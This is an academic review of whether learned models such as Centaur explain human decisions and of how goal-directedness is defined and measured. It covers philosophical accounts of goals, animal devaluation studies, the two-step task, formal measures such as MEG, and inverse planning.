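The value Q of a first choice a is the sum, over the places s it might lead to, of the probability T of getting there times the value V of being there. If a spaceship reaches a planet worth 0.6 with probability 0.7, and otherwise a planet worth 0.2, choosing that spaceship is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

Centaur scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure and 0.96 for matching human performance. Da Pelo and colleagues combined these with a third score, for its range of abilities, to get an overall score of 0.42. The overall score was between 0.32 and 0.51 when they varied the weights.

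The structural score is less reliable than it looks, because the two most heavily weighted verdicts rest on Centaur's general design rather than an inspection of its internal workings. Centaur fails the first requirement because its parameters stay fixed during a session. But its predictions change after each reward, which is added to the text it receives, and a network can in principle keep running estimates in its internal activity without changing its parameters. Centaur might also carry information about where the spaceships lead without an explicit table of probabilities, but testing either possibility would require examining its internal activity.

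Binz and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond people's choices. People take longer over choices when they are more uncertain, and the spread of Centaur's probabilities tracked human response times better than Llama's or the hand-built models' did. Centaur's internal states were also better than Llama's at predicting brain activity recorded while people did the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the first result adds little, because the spread comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned by fitting choices. On the second, they argue that a network and a brain doing the same task may resemble each other statistically without going through the same steps. Both replies seem right, but they show only that the evidence is weak, not that Centaur works differently from people.

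Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that systems that no one claims are cognitive models can match Centaur. They gave five general-purpose language models documents about the two-step task's rewards, and got losses of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51. But when they removed information about the current trial's reward from those documents, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing. The original comparison was unfair because participants do not know the current reward when they choose, but the logical point about functional models does not depend on that comparison.

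### Prediction as an aim and as a yardstick

Predicting behaviour is worthwhile even if it explains nothing. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold and is extremely useful to biologists. A simulated participant could be just as useful for trying out experiments. They argue, however, that Centaur does not yet behave enough like a human participant.

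An accurate predictor can also help researchers improve their explanations. If a theory predicts 70% of choices, the other 30% might be noise, or the theory might be missing something. If a learned model predicts some of those remaining choices, they cannot all be noise, and a researcher can look for what the ones it predicts have in common. This method is called *scientific regret minimisation*.

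Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler model of an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The team turned this into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. In the cases that Centaur got right and the new model got wrong, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it positively. The team therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read how it works.

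*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by using Centaur in place of human participants. Language-model agents develop theories from experiments on 25 simulated people at a time, and the study then tests those theories on ten human experiments. It reports that theories built from simulated data can carry over to people. This is an encouraging way to use Centaur because it does not require trusting the simulation. If the simulated data lead to a bad theory, the human data can expose it.

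### What would make a predictor a process model

On present evidence, Centaur is a predictive model. It could also count as a model of how people decide, without being altered, if researchers found parts of it that correspond to steps in a person's decision. Oh and Gobet note that other networks trained on behaviour contain recognisable mechanisms for memory and planning.

A candidate model of how people decide should first be able to play through an experiment unaided and reproduce its main effects, including people's mistakes. It should do so using the information people had, and with similar limits. Even this would not be enough, since a functional model could do the same.

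A network that predicts people's choices well is a process model of how they decide only if its intermediate steps also yield testable predictions. To test them, researchers must specify which part of the network represents each step, then change that part and check whether the network's choices change as the theory implies. A corresponding change to that step in people should have the same effect on their choices.

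In the two-step task, for example, people plan ahead less and rely more on repeating whatever was rewarded when they have to keep other things in mind. A process model of their planning would need a memory with limited capacity, and filling that memory with other material should make the model plan less too. That shift would have to come from the part of the model that represents memory, not just from learning to imitate transcripts of distracted players.

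## What it takes to have a goal, and how to test for one

If a goal is a state of affairs that someone's behaviour is organised to bring about, that organisation could be a pattern in the behaviour, a state inside the person that causes the behaviour, or the history of learning that shaped it. All three views have defenders, and they nearly always give the same answer about whether a person has a goal, but they give different answers about thermostats and about networks that have learned to reproduce people's choices.

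### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, which lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in plenty of detail really has beliefs and desires.

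The philosopher Robert Nozick worried that this makes goals depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead from the motions of particles would never need to ask what anyone on Wall Street wanted. Dennett replies that they would still be missing something real. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the phone. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian could work out the result of each set of movements separately, but it would not see why the results are all the same unless it grouped the movements together as ways of ordering the shares.

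Like Dennett's Martians, a network trained on records of someone's movements might forecast every step of a walk to a café without containing anything that corresponds to getting coffee. On Dennett's view, the walker still has that goal, because the pattern is in the walker's behaviour whether or not a particular forecaster uses it.

Dennett accepts that the pattern is imperfect. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well, and then there is no further fact about which one is right.

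### Goals as inner states

Realists about goals think that having a goal depends on something inside the person's head, beyond how the person behaves. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, held that to want coffee is to have an inner representation of having coffee that functions as a desire. Together with beliefs about where the coffee is, this representation causes the person to go there. Two people could then behave identically but want different things, and in principle one could discover the difference by looking inside their heads.

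Psychologists often define goals similarly. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) call them representations of future states that an agent is motivated to realise, and review evidence that they affect how the brain processes other information. One brain region involved in movement responds differently to the same grasp depending on whether the aim is to eat the object or to put it somewhere. When people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, activity in several regions followed how useful each object was for the current goal, not just which object it was. Brains evidently carry information about current goals, but this is weaker than Fodor's claim, since the information might be spread across the whole system rather than held in a single representation that drives behaviour.

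In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise two problems for this account. First, different systems can have the same goal but very different inner workings, so there may be no single kind of state to look for. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the head. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow. They also cite recordings of mouse brain cells that tracked the animal's progress through a task, and conclude that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. A realist could answer that progress must be towards something, though that something may be much vaguer than "cheese".

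### Goals as products of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at a system's past, and starts with two kinds of machine learning. In *supervised learning*, a program receives an input, gives an output and then receives the correct answer. The image classifier AlexNet learned to label photographs this way, and its label for one photograph did not affect which photograph came next. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It can therefore learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward but leads to one later.

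Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step it adjusts the estimate to shrink this gap:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door is still 0, the gap is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises and the program comes to open the door because it leads to that room.

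Butlin argues that a system has goals only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this sort of instrumental value. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. A well-known objection is that, on this account, a perfect copy of an adult human that came together by chance would have no goals at first, even if it walked straight to a café and asked for coffee. Butlin accepts this implication. He also says he is describing a minimal kind of agency, not what it is for a person to have a goal in mind or to act on a goal rather than a habit. Acting on a habit learned through rewards can count as pursuing a goal in his sense.

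### A thermostat, a lookup table and a forecasting network

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example, a harder case than the thermostat, is a machine that converses by looking things up. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of a certain length in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins that way and prints the next line.

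Block's argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. Suppose the programmers list only conversations in which the machine's side is trying to sell a car. The machine will praise the engine, lower the price and steer the conversation back whenever the customer changes the subject, even though nothing in it represents a sale.

| | Pattern in behaviour (Dennett) | Inner state (Fodor) | History of learning (Butlin) |
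| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | A goal in the thinnest sense | Only if its setting counts as a representation | No goal |
| Lookup machine | Has the goal of selling the car | No goal | No goal |
| Network that only forecasts a person | No goal of the person's, until it acts by itself | Depends on its inner workings | No goal |

Dennett grants the thermostat a few beliefs and desires, but only marginally. The same mechanism, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If it could also see people shivering and buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to use for anything else, and the case for saying that it wants the room warm would be stronger. The thermostat is a problem for realists because its setting is an inner state that causes behaviour. To exclude it, they have to add a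 requirement, for instance that a goal combine with many different beliefs to produce many different actions.

The lookup machine is the hardest case for Dennett, because the intentional stance predicts its behaviour as well as a human salesman's. One reply is that nobody could build it. With just 1,000 sensible remarks possible at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything real that behaved so flexibly would need a rich inner organisation, and Dennett says his test severely constrains what is inside a believer. This makes the test safer in practice but does not answer Block, whose point concerns what behaviour could establish even in principle.

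Butlin's verdict depends on where the table came from. He counts a program that has stopped learning as an agent if its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. So a system could have goals if reinforcement learning filled in its table, but not if someone typed in the same table by hand.

On Butlin's account, a network such as Centaur, trained only to predict the next item in a transcript, has no goals. During training its outputs never affect what it receives next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another. He says the same of any system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent, however exact the copy. Dennett's test is less strict. While the network only forecasts, the intentional stance tells us about the person, but it doesn't improve on the predictions we can make about the network from knowing it was trained to forecast. But if the network plays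 through an experiment by itself, and we can best predict its choices by supposing that it is after treasure, Dennett's test implies that it has that goal to the extent that the prediction works.

### Representing a goal and having one

A network can represent a person's goal, and forecast better as a result, without having that goal itself. In the same way, a store detective may know which watch a shoplifter is after and use that knowledge to predict which way the shoplifter will turn, but the detective wants the watch to stay where it is.

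A shoplifter who wants a watch and a detective watching the shoplifter both represent the goal of getting the watch, but they use the representation differently. The shoplifter combines it with beliefs about cameras and exits to take steps towards getting the watch, while the detective uses it to predict what the shoplifter will do. A researcher who found a pattern of activity in a network that meant "wants the watch" would therefore still need to find out how the network uses it. If changing the pattern changed the network's forecast of the shoplifter's actions, that would show that the network uses the pattern, but only as a premise about someone else.

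Engineers could easily get a machine across this line by connecting a forecaster's output to a robot that does whatever the person would probably do next. The forecaster's representation of the person's goal would then steer the robot towards the watch. A realist could say that the representation now plays the role of a goal. Butlin would disagree, because the network's training has not changed.

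### Two criteria for goal-directed action

Animal psychologists faced this problem long before anyone built such networks. A chick that runs to its food may want to reach it, or may simply have a disposition to run at food. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling these apart. A goal-directed action has to depend on whether the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on what the outcome is currently worth to the animal (the desire criterion).

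Running towards food can fail the first test. In an experiment that Heyes and Dickinson discussed, a food bowl moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and moved towards the chick if it retreated. The chicks could have eaten by walking away, but they kept chasing the bowl. Rajcic and Søgaard note that Heyes and Dickinson concluded that researchers can test for intention in animals only under strict laboratory conditions.

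The usual test of the second criterion is *outcome devaluation*. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. For each rat, the experimenters then made one kind unattractive by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed less if the injection had been paired with the pellets they had pressed for than if it had been paired with the other kind.

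Every rat had a bad experience with some food, so general queasiness cannot explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing it now led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

Adams found in 1982 that training could remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, but rats that had made 500 did not. This is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. The same result has been hard to show in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

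Failing a devaluation test is ambiguous, because people may not have taken in the change or may have had a different goal. Passing is more informative for an animal or a person, but less so for a network trained on text about people. If its input says that a snack now costs money, a network that predicts people well will predict fewer key presses for the snack, because people would press less. This shows only that the network has learned how people respond to devaluation.

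### The two-step task

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests whether people use knowledge of where their actions lead. In the spaceship version, people first choose between two ships. One goes to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. People then make a second choice on the planet, and the chances that it brings treasure change slowly throughout the task.

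The informative trials are those where a ship flies to its less common destination. Suppose you take the ship that normally flies to red, end up on blue, and find treasure there. If you just repeat what was rewarded, you will take the same ship again, but if you plan, you will take the other ship, which is more likely to get you back to blue.

| What happened on the last trial | Repeats whatever was rewarded | Plans ahead |
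| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Same ship |

(These are tendencies. Neither kind of learner forgets everything before the last trial.)

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on about 200 trials each. Finding treasure made people more likely to take the same ship again, especially when the ship had gone to its usual planet. The usual interpretation is that people mix two systems, a *model-based* one that plans and a *model-free* one that repeats rewarded actions.

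Later work has cast doubt on nearly every part of this. Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a learner could produce the planning pattern without planning, by picking up rules such as "after treasure on blue, take the second ship". Wouter Kool and colleagues found in 2016 that people earn hardly any extra reward by planning in the original version of the task, so someone who doesn't plan may see no point in it. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants much fuller instructions and found that they planned almost all the time. People who plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works can look like they are using a mixture of the two systems.

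A low planning score also doesn't mean that someone acts out of habit. In 2015, Claire Gillan and colleagues compared the task with a devaluation test. People who planned more were also more sensitive to devaluation, but their tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not predict whether they would keep working for something that had lost its value. That makes sense, because both learners in the table are trying to get treasure, so the task is much better at showing how people pursue a goal than whether they have one.

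### Agents and devices

Computer scientists have tried to turn these ideas into measurements. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two descriptions better predicts a system's behaviour. A *device* follows fixed responses to its immediate situation, and an *agent* acts, with occasional errors, to reach some goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

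The test case was a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device description, each move depended only on the last move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. The table gives the loss of each description in nats, and a lower loss means a better fit.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
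| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path also counts as an agent's, so the method doesn't require perfect rationality.

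Another path led toward one balloon and then turned back toward another. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than a model of a device did (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), but a model of an agent that could occasionally switch goals predicted it best (30.30). Applying the method to people without allowing for such switches would misclassify many of them as devices.

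The results also depend on which goals are on the list. The test classifies wall-following as a device's behaviour partly because "stay near a wall" was not one of the four goals. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

### Whether the system would act differently

A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water very well. Nobody thinks that is the rock's goal, but a method that looks only at what a system actually does may have trouble ruling it out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of Orseau's approach and proposes an alternative based on intervention. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size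 if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start trying to go left. It should also switch if the cheese is usually on the left instead. A mouse that goes right regardless is not choosing its direction for the sake of the cheese. This is close to the belief criterion of Heyes and Dickinson, and close to the test that told apart three reasons for walking to a café. As in those cases, the mouse has to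 know about the change, for instance by learning from repeated trials.

One test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. People pass easily, partly because they can be told what has changed. A thermostat fails, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that designed it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that when a program has been trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. Butlin says the finished program is an agent. They disagree about whether a goal must be able to guide what a system does next, or need only explain how it came to do what it does.

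This test can be used to assess a simulated participant. When Centaur played slot machines by itself, in some runs it never switched machines after their payout rates were swapped. In those runs at least, its choices did not depend on their consequences the way a person's do.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that supposing it pursues that thing helps to predict what it does. To measure this, one needs to know what pursuing a goal predicts, and the answer should not assume perfection. For each level of success, they therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible (random in the sense of having maximum entropy, hence the name). For a single decision this gives

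π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s))

U(a, s) is the expected score of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions. β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always picks the best. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/k)

E is the average over what the system actually does, and k is the number of actions. MEG measures, in nats, how much better the best-fitting model of an agent pursuing the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

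For example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes to the cheese a fraction c of the time, the formula reduces to ln 2 + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as systematically related to the cheese. Doubling the value assigned to the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score is higher when there are more decisions or more options.

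An agent scores lower for a goal that is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, an agent that always took the best route scored lower for reaching it, because a random walker would often have got there too. The agent still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest part of the target, because it always headed there. The measure can therefore suggest a more specific goal than the one the agent had.

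MEG also depends heavily on the situations in which one observes the system. A mouse that turns right out of habit scores 0 if the cheese moves around, but the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the score as a measure of evidence, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

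Another option is to examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through a text grid to a goal square. They could decode a rough map from its internal activity, including its own position and the goal's. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. The model may have acquired a second goal of collecting keys, or misjudged whether the key would help. We can't tell which from the behaviour alone, or from a map of where things are.

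### Whether everything has a goal

The most serious objection to all such measures is that, with no limit on the candidate goals, everything passes. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. It believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, so it stays put, exactly as predicted. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and might have precisely that goal. MEG has the same weakness. If one allows goals that concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. (A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits any behaviour.)

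Dennett replies that attributing a goal to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. We saw that it was going to stand still and made up a desire to match. This seems right, and it suggests choosing a goal using some of the behaviour and testing it on the rest. The lectern's goal would pass this test too, so we should also check whether a goal predicts behaviour better than the simplest alternative. The lectern's supposed desire to remain at the centre of the civilised world predicts no better than "it stays where it is".

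MacDermott and colleagues restrict the candidate goals instead. One can consider only goals about the state of the world, such as where the cheese ends up, and leave out those about the system's own actions. Or one can penalise complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues do in the general version of their method, where a goal counts for less the longer its description. Kenton and colleagues' requirement also rules out the lectern, because the lectern would stand still whatever the consequences.

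All these replies leave something for the observer to choose, whether the variables, the language for describing goals or the changes that count as a fair test. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a *reference frame*. They argue that each of the four properties an agent needs depends on a prior choice. The system needs a boundary, but the boundary around a person using a stick could be drawn with or without the stick. It must be the source of its own actions, which depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Its goals must be meaningful, which takes some principle for ruling out the lectern's. And it must adapt, which depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

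Rajcic and Søgaard go further and say that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's parameters. The classifier did no better than chance, but they acknowledge that the classifier itself may be at fault. Raw parameters are also an unpromising source of information about goals, and Arghal and colleagues did find information about the goal in their model's activity.

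The argument about frames is better, but it supports less than it may seem to. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a train has a definite speed once the frame is chosen. Similarly, once an experimenter has fixed what counts as the mouse, the cheese and a change in the ice, whether the mouse adapts is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they show only that several choices are possible. They leave open how to choose between them, and mention predictive power as one candidate principle. This is roughly the position of Dennett, who thinks we can choose whether to take the intentional stance but that how well it works doesn't depend on us.

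The choice of frame rarely determines whether people have goals at all, but it matters much more for which goal we ascribe to them. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three descriptions predict the same run through the maze, so we can only tell them apart by offering the mouse a different piece of cheese or another food.

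## Inferring a person's goals from what they do

An experimenter can find out what a mouse was after by offering it a different food, but someone watching a person can usually only observe what the person does. The main method for inferring goals from observed actions, in both psychology and computer science, is *inverse planning*. The observer works out which goals would have made the actions sensible, which reverses ordinary planning, where the goal is known and the actions have to be worked out.

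### Inverse planning at a fork in the path

The method has four steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the person did anything.
2. For each goal, work out how a planner pursuing it would act, as a probability for every available action.
3. Note the probability that each goal gave to what the person actually did.
4. Multiply that by the goal's prior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

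After the next action, the observer repeats the last three steps with the new probabilities as priors.

The second step needs a planner. Most researchers assume one that is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over all available actions gives each action's probability. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness uses the same rule, and β again sets how strongly the person favours better actions.

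Suppose Maya comes to a fork. The left path is 2 steps from coffee and 4 from the library, and the right path is the reverse. If the value of a path is minus the number of steps, and β is 1, the probability that she turns left when she wants coffee is

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018) = 0.88

If she wants the library, it is 0.12. With equal priors, a single left turn therefore makes coffee 88% likely.

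| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She turns left if she wants coffee | 88% | 62% |
| She turns left if she wants the library | 12% | 38% |
| She wants coffee, given one left turn | 88% | 62% |
| She wants coffee, given left turns at two such forks | 98% | 73% |

Both columns describe the same behaviour, but an observer who assumes β = 0.25 needs four left turns to become as confident as the other observer is after one. The inference therefore depends partly on how rational the observer assumes the person to be, and a wrong assumption about how someone plans can lead the observer to the wrong goal. It also depends on the prior. If Maya goes to the library on nine mornings out of ten, one left turn at β = 1 raises the probability of coffee from 10% to only 45%.

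### Watching dots in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, they saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting place.

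Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with the much simpler rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average judgements.

| Task | One fixed goal | Goal may change | Goal with a possible subgoal | Last movement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
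| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does very well in the first two tasks, because a dot that is heading for something usually moves towards it. The best evidence for inverse planning comes from the few paths where the two make different predictions. On one path, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shorter way to B. The dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely. They apparently reasoned that an alien who wanted B would have used the gap.

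The third task separates the models much more clearly. When a dot made the same detour from several starting places, people expected it to make that detour again. A model with subgoals can predict this, but one that attributes every detour to a change of mind can't. A model with subgoals could also explain every stray step by adding another subgoal. Bayes' rule discourages this because complicated goals have lower priors, so they become probable only if they explain a large detour or the same detour repeatedly.

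The best value of β also depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first task it was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal, which had to treat every change of direction as noise, and 2.0 for the model that allowed the goal to change. An estimate of how irrational someone is may therefore partly reflect what is missing from the observer's list of goals.

These correlations show how people attribute goals, but not whether they do so accurately. The experimenters drew the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no actual goals against which to check the participants' judgments.

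### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers came to the same problem because it is easier to find a good driver than to write down a reward function for good driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that scores well on a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the reverse task, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with a policy, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. The set is large, so an algorithm needs a further criterion for choosing one.

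For some purposes it doesn't matter which reward function is right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a driver's reward is one weight times speed, minus another weight times the number of near misses. A program that matches the driver's average speed and average number of near misses earns the same average reward as the driver, whatever the two weights are. But matching those averages doesn't show how the driver would trade speed against near misses, and the program would need that information on a road where it couldn't match both.

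Later work mostly replaced perfect optimality with noisy rationality and put a prior on reward functions, which makes it the same method as inverse planning. A goal such as "reach the café" is a reward function that gives a reward in only one place. More general reward functions can describe people with several concerns at once. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey of the field gives the example of using recorded car journeys to learn a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed when approaching a difficult motorway merge.

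### Plans that fail

People often fail because they didn't think far enough ahead, which makes noisy rationality an odd theory of mistakes. It assumes that the person has in effect planned all the way to the goal, in order to give each action its true value, and then slipped when choosing.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. A short-sighted player uses a key on the first of two doors and then has none for the second. The researchers modelled the player as a planner that searches a limited, randomly chosen amount, heads for the most promising place it has found, and then plans again. The observer algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the player has gone beyond it, and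 discards guesses that predicted the wrong moves. This takes much less computing than working out the best route to every goal in advance.

In a small pilot, in which eight people judged ten paths, this method's inferences correlated 0.89 with theirs, against 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning with noisy rationality. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with more people and more kinds of mistake. In its clearest example, a player unlocks the first door on the way to a red gem, which puts the gem out of reach. People became confident at that moment that the player wanted the red gem, but the noisy-rationality model shifted probability towards the yellow gem because it was the only one the player could still get.

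Alanqary and colleagues also had people watch someone stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the stack read "paer", people concluded that the word was "pear". The noisy-rationality model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. A model that allowed for confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips of the hand correlated 0.86 with people's judgements on this task and 0.87 on the gem task. It was slightly worse than simpler models when the only mistakes were slips, which β describes well.

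Unlike the aliens, some players in the 2020 study were real people, so the method's guesses could be checked against their actual goals, though there were only five human players. Three quarters of the way through, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method picked the correct gem out of three 79% of the time and the correct word out of five 73% of the time. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the work, worried that the method assumes knowledge of how the person plans. The simulations partly support this concern. When simulated players judged their progress towards a word by a much cruder rule than the method assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, though such players also behave more randomly and their goals would be hard for anyone to infer.

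### What form a goal takes

Many goals involve something other than reaching a place such as a gem or a café. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to the goals of helping or hindering someone else. If Tom is trying to get up a hill, the model can give a helper a reward that rises when Tom's does, and a hinderer a reward that falls when Tom's rises. An observer then has to work out Tom's goal to understand what the helper or hinderer is doing.

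Reward functions can express this, as well as trade-offs like the driver's. But they usually score only the present situation and action, so a goal such as "hit the bin three times in a row without stepping on the rug" is awkward to describe. The score for that goal depends on what has already happened, so the description of the situation would have to include a record of past events.

A short program can represent a person's goal. For *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual room, then translated each game into a program that scores a record of someone's play. They then built a system that generates new games of this kind. When its games stayed close to the types people had invented, human judges could not tell them from the games people made.

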